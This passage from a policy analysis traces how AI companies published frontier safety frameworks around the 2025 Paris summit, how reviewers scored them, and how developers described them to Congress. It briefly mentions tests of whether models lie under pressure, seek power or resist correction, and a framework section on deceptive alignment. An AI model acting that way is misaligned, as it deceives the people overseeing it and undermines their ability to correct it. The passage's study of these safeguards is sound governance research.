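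| IBM | None | Summarised its existing governance practices instead |
| Samsung | None | Published a framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu AI | None | Missed the deadline |
| 01.AI*, MiniMax* | None | Missed the deadline |

METR seems to list the frameworks in order of publication, which would put G42 and Cohere between Meta on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February. If so, companies published five frameworks in the sixteen months before February 2025 and six in the first eight days of that month. Google DeepMind also revised its framework that week, and DevX quotes a post by the company's Anca Dragan announcing the update on 4 February.

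Six companies published their frameworks in the last eight days before the Paris summit. This is much stronger evidence that government action influenced the timing than a single framework published soon after a government act would be. If each company had picked a day at random between the Seoul and Paris summits, the chance of all six falling in those eight days would be less than one in a billion. Companies watch each other, so their choices were not independent, but no other rule or request set a deadline for that week.

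Meta also gave the promise as its reason when it announced its framework, which it described as "in line with the commitment we made at last year's global AI Seoul Summit" (Meta, 2025).

Some companies seem to have worked on their frameworks until the last moment. Microsoft's was dated a Saturday and Amazon's a Sunday. Amazon's file name, which appears in METR's comparison of the frameworks, includes "2-7-final-2-9", so Amazon may have considered a version final on the 7th and then changed it. The xAI draft was dated the opening day of the summit and still had gaps where numbers should have been.

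All twelve developers with a framework had signed the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. This suggests that signing may have led companies to publish, but a company willing to publish would also have been more willing to sign. The timing is better evidence that the commitments had an effect, because willingness alone does not explain why so many companies published in the same week.

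### What the new frameworks kept from the Seoul text

In March 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks available by then, quoting from the companies' documents. It looked for nine elements it had earlier found in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which had all nine. The next table matches seven of the elements to promises made in Seoul and shows how many of the seven frameworks first published in 2025 contained each one.

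| Promise in Seoul | METR's element | Present in | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure unreleased model weights | Model weight security | 7 of 7 | |
| Explain changes of approach | Policy for updates | 7 of 7 | |
| Apply other safeguards | Deployment mitigations | 6 of 7 | Cohere |
| Set thresholds | Capability thresholds | 5 of 7 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Assign responsibility | Accountability | 5 of 7 | xAI, NVIDIA |
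| Do not deploy if risk stays too high | Conditions for halting deployment | 4 of 7 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Do not develop if risk stays too high | Conditions for halting development | 3 of 7 | Amazon, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The more a promise might burden a company, the fewer companies included it. Every company discussed security and future updates, but only Meta, G42 and Microsoft included conditions for halting both development and deployment. The Seoul commitments match METR's list only approximately, because a company could set its thresholds in terms of risk, while METR looked for thresholds based on capabilities. The match is still close enough to show that a company could publish on time and leave out the strictest part of what it had signed.

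#### Meta

Meta followed the Seoul wording most closely. It cites the commitments in the first sentence of its framework (Meta, 2025) and applies the framework to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a phrase that also appears in the Seoul definition of frontier AI. Meta also promises to keep catastrophic risks "within tolerable levels" and to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk.

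This is better evidence of influence than a shared topic such as cyberattacks, which Meta could have taken from elsewhere. The Seoul text influenced the scope of Meta's framework and probably its commitment to stop.

However, Meta set its critical threshold high. A model reaches it only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network. If a model reaches the threshold, Meta pauses development and checks whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe. If it finds such barriers, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again, which could lead to a lower rating.

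Meta also weakened the security requirement for its most dangerous models, promising protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to security for models at the next level down. The Seoul text has no exception for commercial cost.

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the threshold for cyber risks as very high and the safeguards as unpromising. The Center for AI Policy criticised Meta for covering only deliberate misuse, but welcomed its acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, a significant concession from a company known for releasing its model weights.

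#### Microsoft, Amazon and G42

Microsoft, Amazon and G42 took more from the earlier frameworks. Microsoft grades each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, the names OpenAI had used for its risk levels since 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, uses Anthropic's approach of requiring stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold.

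A company that needs a document by a fixed date has an obvious reason to adapt an existing one, and the result can still be good. Microsoft's and G42's frameworks included all nine of METR's elements, and Microsoft described each level separately for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

Amazon's framework is thinner, with one critical threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses a threshold, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards". METR found that the framework has conditions for halting deployment but not development. G42's initial list includes only biological and cyber threats, and omits any form of autonomy.

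#### Cohere and NVIDIA

Cohere departed furthest from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". According to METR, Cohere concentrates on risks to its business customers, including malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Insecure code in a customer's product is mostly not a severe risk in that sense. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere also explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because it considers the studies of these dangers too immature. Most companies gave no reason for the risks they left out.

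In the British government's press release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, listed misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as the most pressing concerns. The text Cohere signed was about catastrophic risks, but the framework it later wrote was about the concerns Gomez had listed.

NVIDIA's list of risks covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and large-scale unlawful discrimination. None of the three earlier frameworks had a category for discrimination, but the first draft of the EU's code of practice did. NVIDIA may have taken its list from the code and only its deadline from the Seoul commitments. NVIDIA's framework did not set capability thresholds.

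#### Google DeepMind's revision

Google DeepMind added a section on deceptive alignment to the February 2025 version of its framework, but weakened its commitment in one respect. It calls its measures recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The Seoul text does not make a company's promises conditional on what its competitors do, though the warning is understandable because one cautious company cannot protect the public from a reckless competitor.

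### From xAI's draft to its final framework

xAI (2025) met the deadline with an eight-page draft that applied only to "future models not currently in development". Even if xAI had followed the draft perfectly, it would not have covered the Grok models it was offering at the time. The company promised an updated version within three months.

The draft listed tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, but the limit for each was "X%", followed by an example. For four of the tests, xAI also gave an existing model's score.

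| Test | Example limit in the draft | Score of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory work | 15% | 35.4%, best models in January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 |
| WMDP-Cyber, on hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 30% | 35%, leading model in 2024 |

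All four example limits were below what existing models could score. Under the draft, safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok's results were within the final limits, so a competitive model would have needed safeguards that made it refuse or fail many of the questions. If the final limits had been similar, the framework would have been among the strictest of its kind and the easiest for outsiders to check.

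xAI (2025) released the draft again with the date 20 February, still with a promise of an update within three months. It then missed its original target of 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues note exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests and came without a model card, the usual report on a new model's tests.

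The final framework, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, set limits on two tests, neither of which is among the four in the table. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI kept the 50% figure that the draft had given as an example for MASK, but dropped the draft's example limits for a model's tendency to seek power or resist correction.

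The restricted-question limit measures how often the model's safeguards let a dangerous question through. This is different from what the draft's tests or a capability threshold in Anthropic's framework measure, and it gives little information about what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards.

The company also softened its language about emergencies. In the draft, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, but in the final version it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. Similarly, benchmark results determined whether safeguards were adequate in the draft, while the need for some safeguards "may depend" on them in the final version.

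The final framework is more usable than the draft, though its promises are weaker. It applies to xAI's current models and identifies five steps in making biological or chemical weapons at which filters should block help. xAI chose these steps with outside specialists, including NIST and RAND. The Seoul text asked companies to seek advice from trusted outsiders on their thresholds, and this consultation fits that request better than anything in the draft. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that xAI, in a survey response, described its framework as substantially implemented.

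Later versions of xAI's framework show more influence from law. On 31 December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI issued a new version called a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", matching the statute's name for the required document (xAI, 2025). The version of 30 June 2026 uses terms from the safety chapter of the EU code and credits the code in a footnote (xAI, 2026).

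### How reviewers rated the frameworks

The UK AI Safety Institute published *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) on 5 February 2025, the same week as the companies' frameworks. The paper summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain. It grouped the practices under risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance, but did not score companies. Meta had already published its framework and the other companies had only days left before the summit, so the public version came too late to help much with the first round.

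The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories soon after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled the promise in full. According to ITU, four of these were listed in the group's tracker as partly compliant and six as falling short.

METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, examined the frameworks in more detail. METR does not give scores, but its lists can be tallied to show how many of the nine elements each framework had. METR repeated the comparison in December 2025, after some companies had revised their frameworks.

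| Company | METR elements, March 2025 | METR elements, December 2025 | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | 8% |

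METR records whether a framework contains an element, however weak. In March it counted xAI's draft as having capability thresholds, although the draft still gave the limits as "X%". METR's records are therefore useful for seeing which parts of the general design a company adopted, but of little use for judging how much it committed to.

Stelling and colleagues, who produced the SaferAI scores, tried to measure the strength of the commitments. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% for exemplary detail, and scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". They gave equal weight to risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

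Surprisingly, Meta ranked just above Google DeepMind, mainly because it described concrete threat scenarios and made more detailed promises about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary language. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, covered a broader range of safety practices and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, a conflict of interest the researchers disclose.

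The standard was also deliberately high. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored only 54%. Even so, a company with the median score of 18% could have roughly tripled it by adopting the best answers from other companies' frameworks.

In Seoul, companies had promised to say when a severe risk would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the level of risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

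Rushing did not obviously make the frameworks worse. The seven frameworks first published in 2025 have a median SaferAI score of 18%, compared with 20% for the five published earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI score far higher than the rest, but Magic and Naver, which published months before the deadline, score lower than every company that first published in 2025 except Cohere. This comparison is rough because some companies revised their frameworks before SaferAI scored them, but it suggests that a company's own priorities mattered more than how close to the deadline it published.

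### Why some companies kept the promise and others did not

The two governments attached no penalty to the commitments, but they set a deadline and asked for a public document, so anyone could check on 10 February whether a company had published one. The White House commitments included neither a deadline nor a request for such a document, and they had not led Meta, Microsoft or Amazon to publish a framework.

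Publishing a framework placed little burden on a company, which chose its own thresholds and tests, had several examples to adapt, and could revise the document later. Missing the deadline could be embarrassing, especially for a large company whose representatives were due to meet ministers in Paris. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

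Expected regulation may have added to the incentive. In the Seoul press release, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". A company that agreed with him would have expected to need a framework eventually. But this expectation existed both before and after February 2025, so it cannot by itself explain the rush.

The pressure worked much better on American companies than on others. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework for severe risks, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, published one.

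Location does not fully explain which companies published. G42 and TII are both from the United Arab Emirates, but only G42 published, with SaferAI's help. Mistral missed the deadline even though its own government was hosting the summit. The company had opposed legal duties on general models in 2023, so it may have had little interest in publishing a document about the dangers of its models. Mistral later signed the EU's code, which was backed by a binding law, whereas companies that kept the Seoul promise stood to gain only a better reputation.

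Some companies could also argue that the commitments barely applied to them. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories had no such model. This may explain why IBM described its general governance and Samsung wrote about AI on devices. It is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing, because every signatory had agreed to publish a framework, and Naver and G42 did so without leading the field.

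Not every company that signed the commitments followed through. The press release quoted Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, as looking forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, but Inflection never published one.

### A real change in practice, or compliance on paper

On an optimistic reading, the deadline spread good practice to companies that would otherwise have waited. Microsoft and G42 went from having no framework to one with all nine of METR's elements. Meta committed in writing to withhold some models and developed better threat scenarios than companies with older frameworks. Even a weak document gives outsiders something to criticise. If xAI had not published a draft, critics could not have identified what it later removed.

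On a pessimistic reading, companies produced whatever would count as a framework. Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, xAI submitted a form with blank spaces, and only half of the twelve frameworks in March 2025 had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Zhang and colleagues cite the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that developers have a strong incentive to comply superficially because pausing is so expensive.

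The pessimistic reading fits Cohere, NVIDIA and the xAI draft well, but is too harsh on Microsoft, G42 and Meta, which wrote much more than they needed to avoid embarrassment. This evidence does not show whether the companies changed how they train or release models, because reviewers read only what companies had written. A company's documents can leave out careful tests that it runs, or include tests that it doesn't.

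In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies did not meet this condition, because they had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

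## What developers told lawmakers about their own frameworks

Critics suspect that AI companies wrote their safety frameworks to persuade lawmakers that binding rules were unnecessary, or to influence what those rules would require. The companies' statements to the US Congress are a reasonable test of this, because voluntary measures are unlikely to prevent a law unless lawmakers hear about them. Anthropic and OpenAI both described their frameworks to senators in December 2023. Neither argued that a framework removed the need for a law, but Anthropic later cited its own framework as a reason to keep the law flexible.

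### The theory of pre-emptive self-regulation

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explained how companies can head off a law by regulating themselves. They studied pollution but thought the basic argument applied more widely. Their 1998 working paper version quotes a director of the American home-appliance makers' association who openly stated this motive: "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government."

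The model is a game in three stages. Companies first choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily, if at all. People who suffer from the pollution then decide whether to campaign for a stricter rule, and if they do, both sides lobby the government. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rule results.

Campaigning is costly because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. They have no reason to campaign if:

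benefit of the extra cut a campaign would win ≤ cost of organising + cost of lobbying

Companies make the smallest voluntary cut that meets this condition, provided that:

cost of the voluntary cut < cost of the cut the government would otherwise require + cost of lobbying against it

Suppose the government would otherwise require a cut costing the industry $50 million, and fighting the rule would cost another $10 million. Companies would then spend up to $60 million to avoid the campaign. If people would settle for a cut costing $30 million, the companies would save $30 million by making it.

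If organising is so costly that nobody would campaign, companies do nothing. As organising gets cheaper, companies have to offer more. If it gets too cheap, people may accept only a cut costing more than $60 million, in which case the companies will fight the rule instead. Companies can pre-empt a rule in more situations if they coordinate, because otherwise each is tempted to leave the cost to the others.

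Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on seventeen toxic chemicals that the US government did not regulate at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of industrial output were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation. They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. The result supports the theory, but conservationists can also put pressure on a company as customers or neighbours, even when there is no prospect of a law.

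Applied to AI frameworks, the theory suggests that companies will act when a rule is a credible threat, do just enough to weaken support for it, and then point to what they have done. The last step is not in the formal model, in which people observe the voluntary cut directly. But outsiders cannot see how an AI company tests its models, so the company has to tell them. The working paper mentions a precedent from the chemical industry, where Union Carbide reportedly cited the industry's voluntary "Responsible Care" programme as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices.

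The model fits AI less well in two respects. Companies in the model always lobby for weaker rules, whereas some AI developers asked for strict ones. Companies in the model also cannot take back a voluntary cut, for example because they have built it into their factories or tied their brand to it, but an AI developer can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

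Maxwell and colleagues show that pre-emption can leave everyone better off, because people get a real improvement without paying for a campaign. Their proof assumes that one side's lobbying does not much change how well the other side's works. The benefit also depends on the improvement lasting, and people who give up a campaign in exchange for a framework may later find that the company has withdrawn the part they cared about.

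### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be critical to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), he proposed a new American or global agency and discussed how it could license AI programs. The law firm Pillsbury noted that several senators, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal agency.

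Altman had no framework to cite, since OpenAI published its own seven months later. His request for a licensing agency also doesn't fit the theory well, because such an agency could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. But the request carried fairly little risk. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, as European lawmakers were already doing. OpenAI had lobbied against strict duties in Europe, where it faced an actual draft law.

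Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, four days after the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments. By then the threat of legislation had grown somewhat. A bipartisan group of senators stressed that a law was urgently needed, according to Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that six months of work with biosecurity experts had shown that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in using biology to cause harm, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from the pace of progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

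He recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to trained models, and that developers be required to meet stringent cybersecurity standards. He also recommended that new models have to pass rigorous safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and before release. His third recommendation was that the government fund research on how to measure what models can do, with NIST overseeing the testing.

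Amodei cited the White House commitments as a starting point for legislation. He said legislation could go further by requiring tests for all models and setting standards they must pass before deployment. He acknowledged that such standards could slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome". This suggests that Anthropic was not trying to persuade Congress that voluntary measures were enough.

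He did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic had probably been drafting it since June and published it eight weeks after the hearing. If the policy's main purpose had been to forestall a federal law, the hearing would have been an obvious occasion to announce it. Companies often prefer to wait until a document is finished, so the omission is only modest evidence against that motive. However, OpenAI later told the British government and the Senate about a framework it had not yet completed.

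The day after Amodei testified, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for promoting safety and best practices (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). Such coordination makes pre-emption easier. But the four companies did not adopt frameworks together, and Microsoft published its first framework almost seventeen months after Anthropic did.

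### The Senate forum of December 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums" with experts, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The eighth, on 6 December 2023, covered alignment and "doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, lists statements by Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's head of preparedness Aleksander Mądry, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the venture capitalist Martin Casado, among others.

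Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) has a section on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He explained the policy's safety levels and told senators that it implicitly required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. He called such policies a "valuable prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation" and offered to share with policymakers what Anthropic learned from using its own.

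He also said that senior British officials had encouraged other developers to propose similar policies. Anthropic was thus using one government's approval of its framework to recommend the design to another.

Twelve days before OpenAI published its framework, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) described the framework's four risk categories, a process for finding dangers the company had not thought of, an internal advisory body, and thresholds that would trigger changes to security, development and deployment. Mądry presented this work as one more way of meeting the July commitments. He did not offer the framework as a model for legislation, and he neither asked for a law nor opposed one.

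By December, both companies were asking for less regulation than their chief executives had earlier in the year. Altman had asked for a new agency and Amodei for mandatory tests, but Kaplan mentioned only "potential" regulation and Mądry mentioned none. This part of the federal record best fits the forestalling theory, because the specific requests disappeared just as the companies had their own frameworks to describe.

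But there are more ordinary explanations. Amodei's hearing was about principles for regulation, while the forum was about technical risk, and both companies sent scientists to it. President Biden had also signed his executive order five weeks before the forum, so the federal government was no longer waiting for Congress to act.

A law was still a real possibility. Senator Mike Rounds told reporters that day that his group was considering "five or six" bills, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) told participants that AI posed immediate and long-term risks if left unchecked. The group released a roadmap in May 2024. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) welcomed it as an important step "toward tangible legislation", which also implies that a law was still far off.

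Under the theory, 2023 was a promising time for pre-emption because a federal law was possible but not inevitable. But Congress fails to pass most legislation that senators call urgent, and neither statement shows that hearing about the frameworks made senators less inclined to legislate.

### Anthropic's essay of October 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic set out its position in much more detail in *The case for targeted regulation*. It urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to badly designed, knee-jerk rules. As evidence of urgency, it cited a test on real software problems, where the best score had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year.

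The essay describes responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it". Anthropic thought companies should adopt RSPs voluntarily but also wanted enforceable rules, because society would demand reassurance that companies were keeping their promises. At the time, the public had no way to check whether any company was following its policy.

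From its experience, Anthropic drew three requirements for a good law:

- **Transparency.** Companies would have to publish a policy describing their capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers, and publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. There would be some way to verify that these statements were accurate.
- **Incentives.** Companies would also need a reason to make their policies strong, as Anthropic had told Newsom in August. Regulators could name the threats a policy must address and leave the details to companies, or set standards for the policy, or hold companies to account if they fell obviously below the best existing practice.
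- **Simplicity and focus.** The law should be as "surgical" as possible, and avoid burdens that have nothing to do with preventing catastrophes.

Anthropic was unsure which incentive would work best but felt strongly that any of them should be flexible, since the technology was changing quickly.

This is a much lighter law than the one Amodei described in July 2023, which would have required every new model to pass government-backed tests before release. Fifteen months later, Anthropic wanted companies to publish their own thresholds and face some pressure to make them good. Its framework now served both as a model for the law and as a reason to leave the details to companies.

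Anthropic could have made this change in good faith, based on experience. It told California legislators during the debate on SB 1047 that it had found its own policy hard to apply, and a fixed test written into law in 2023 might have become outdated. But Anthropic also had the same commercial reason to favour a light law as it did during that debate.

Researchers outside the companies had made a similar case for flexibility. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compared specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing models, with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Because safety practices were still immature, the paper recommended starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules over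 time.

However, Schuett and colleagues made close supervision a condition. They assumed that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they wanted regulators and third parties to monitor how developers applied the principles, and governments to urgently build the necessary expertise. Anthropic put less weight on supervision, asking for "some mechanism" of verification without specifying one. Without close supervision, a flexible law leaves companies to judge themselves, roughly as voluntary frameworks already did.

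Anthropic published the essay about a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had been the most immediate threat of regulation in the United States. The essay asked for a federal law, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow. This counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted no law at all, because according to the theory, a company trying only to pre-empt a rule should relax when the threat recedes.

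Anthropic also rejected the idea, promoted by other developers in Europe, of regulating uses of AI rather than general models. Regulating uses would have put most of the burden on Anthropic's customers. Anthropic argued that it makes more sense to regulate the model itself because people can use a general model for almost anything.

The essay is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to shape a binding rule, but not that it wanted to prevent one. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 came closer to using voluntary measures as a reason not to legislate, but it cited the White House commitments rather than a framework.

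### Research on industry influence

Public statements can mislead, because companies may say something else in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what companies say in private through 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The participants included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and a few Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

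The 17 expert interviews covered what policy would serve the public interest, what companies wanted, and which channels of influence mattered most. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in nine.

Examples of agenda-setting in the paper by Wei and colleagues include Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments. An executive at an American think tank said that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The head of another think tank saw them as an attempt to show policymakers that companies were building the technology thoughtfully. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

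The figure of 15 therefore covers talk of an AI arms race with China, warnings about innovation, and attempts to turn political questions into technical ones, not just experts' view that frameworks were a lobbying tool.

The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices made law because they would avoid new compliance costs while their competitors had to catch up. This motive fits the frameworks better than a desire to forestall regulation does. Another expert thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety. Wanting an advantage over competitors and wanting to protect the public would both lead a company to offer its framework as a model for law, so the offer alone is not evidence of which motive it had.

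The study's sample was small and not random. The interviewers showed participants a list of possible channels, which may have prompted them to mention some they would not have thought of. The answers show which channels the experts considered important, not how much any channel changed a policy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by then, so the experts could not have judged how companies would use the later ones.

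Companies also influence policy through written comments to federal agencies. One analyst told Wei and colleagues that many companies had commented on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that use or build AI. NIST completed it in January 2023, eight months before the first frontier safety framework, so the companies could not have cited one in their comments.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a larger study of how companies resist regulation in general, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The claim that companies already have adequate safety measures was not among these three, so if companies have used their frameworks to argue against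 regulation, it does not seem to have been their main argument.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence produces policy that benefits the industry but harms the public. In the best-known version, established companies ask for strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Altman's proposal for licences was open to this accusation, as was any law based on a framework that only large companies already had.

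*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes centralised government regulation of AI, nonetheless finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, although large ones have often exploited existing rules. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory costs are no real barrier to a company that can afford a billion-dollar training run.

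Anthropic took a similar position in October 2024, when it answered common objections. It wanted simple tests that would quickly clear models incapable of causing a catastrophe, without further delay for their developers. It also said that rules should neither favour nor penalise models with public weights unless tests showed a difference in risk. A law written this way would do little to protect Anthropic from small competitors, though that would depend heavily on who designed the tests.

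Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would secure weak rules or none. Most also did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, which at that stage included hardly any binding rules.

The more serious objection to the frameworks is that they could lead to weak rules. Lawmakers who start from a company's document will tend to discuss thresholds, tests and safeguards, and may give less thought to licensing or liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because policymakers know they lack expertise and turn to companies that have it but also have their own interests. Anthropic's request for incentives as well as transparency partly answers this objection, but Anthropic was also advising on what those incentives should be.

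Critics made both versions of the charge again in autumn 2026. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

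Amodei's proposals the following month were much stricter. In the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He had returned to roughly his position of July 2023, when he accepted that safety standards might slow development, though he still opposed a general pause.

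David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The waiting period doesn't fit that description well, because it would delay the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. A power to block training is easier to abuse, since an established company could press the government to use it against a newcomer.

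## Regulation compared with safety advocacy as the driver of design

The main alternative to regulation as an explanation for the frameworks is that safety researchers, some inside the companies and others in small groups close to them, designed the frameworks and persuaded the companies to adopt them. The record supports this for most of the main features. But many of these researchers also wanted their design to become law, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

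### Where the design features came from

The fullest early source is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), which proposed testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them harmfully. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others included Paul Christiano of ARC, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both later helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice.

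The paper sets out steps for a developer at each stage of a model's life. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier or smaller models for warning signs and tries to forecast what the new one will do. It repeats the tests at regular intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, it delays or pauses the run, finds out why the problem arose, and changes its methods or trains a weaker model. It also uses test results to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A model that may have dangerous capabilities gets stronger security against outsiders, staff and the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues also advised against promising investors or customers a release date, so that developers would remain free to hold a model back.

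But the paper did not fix levels of danger in advance or match safeguards to each level. METR and Anthropic added this if-then structure in September 2023. METR thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing and language. It also thanks the many people who had worked on similar ideas, so some features may have older sources than those in the table.

| Feature | Early source | First government text with something similar |
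|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, before May 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 |
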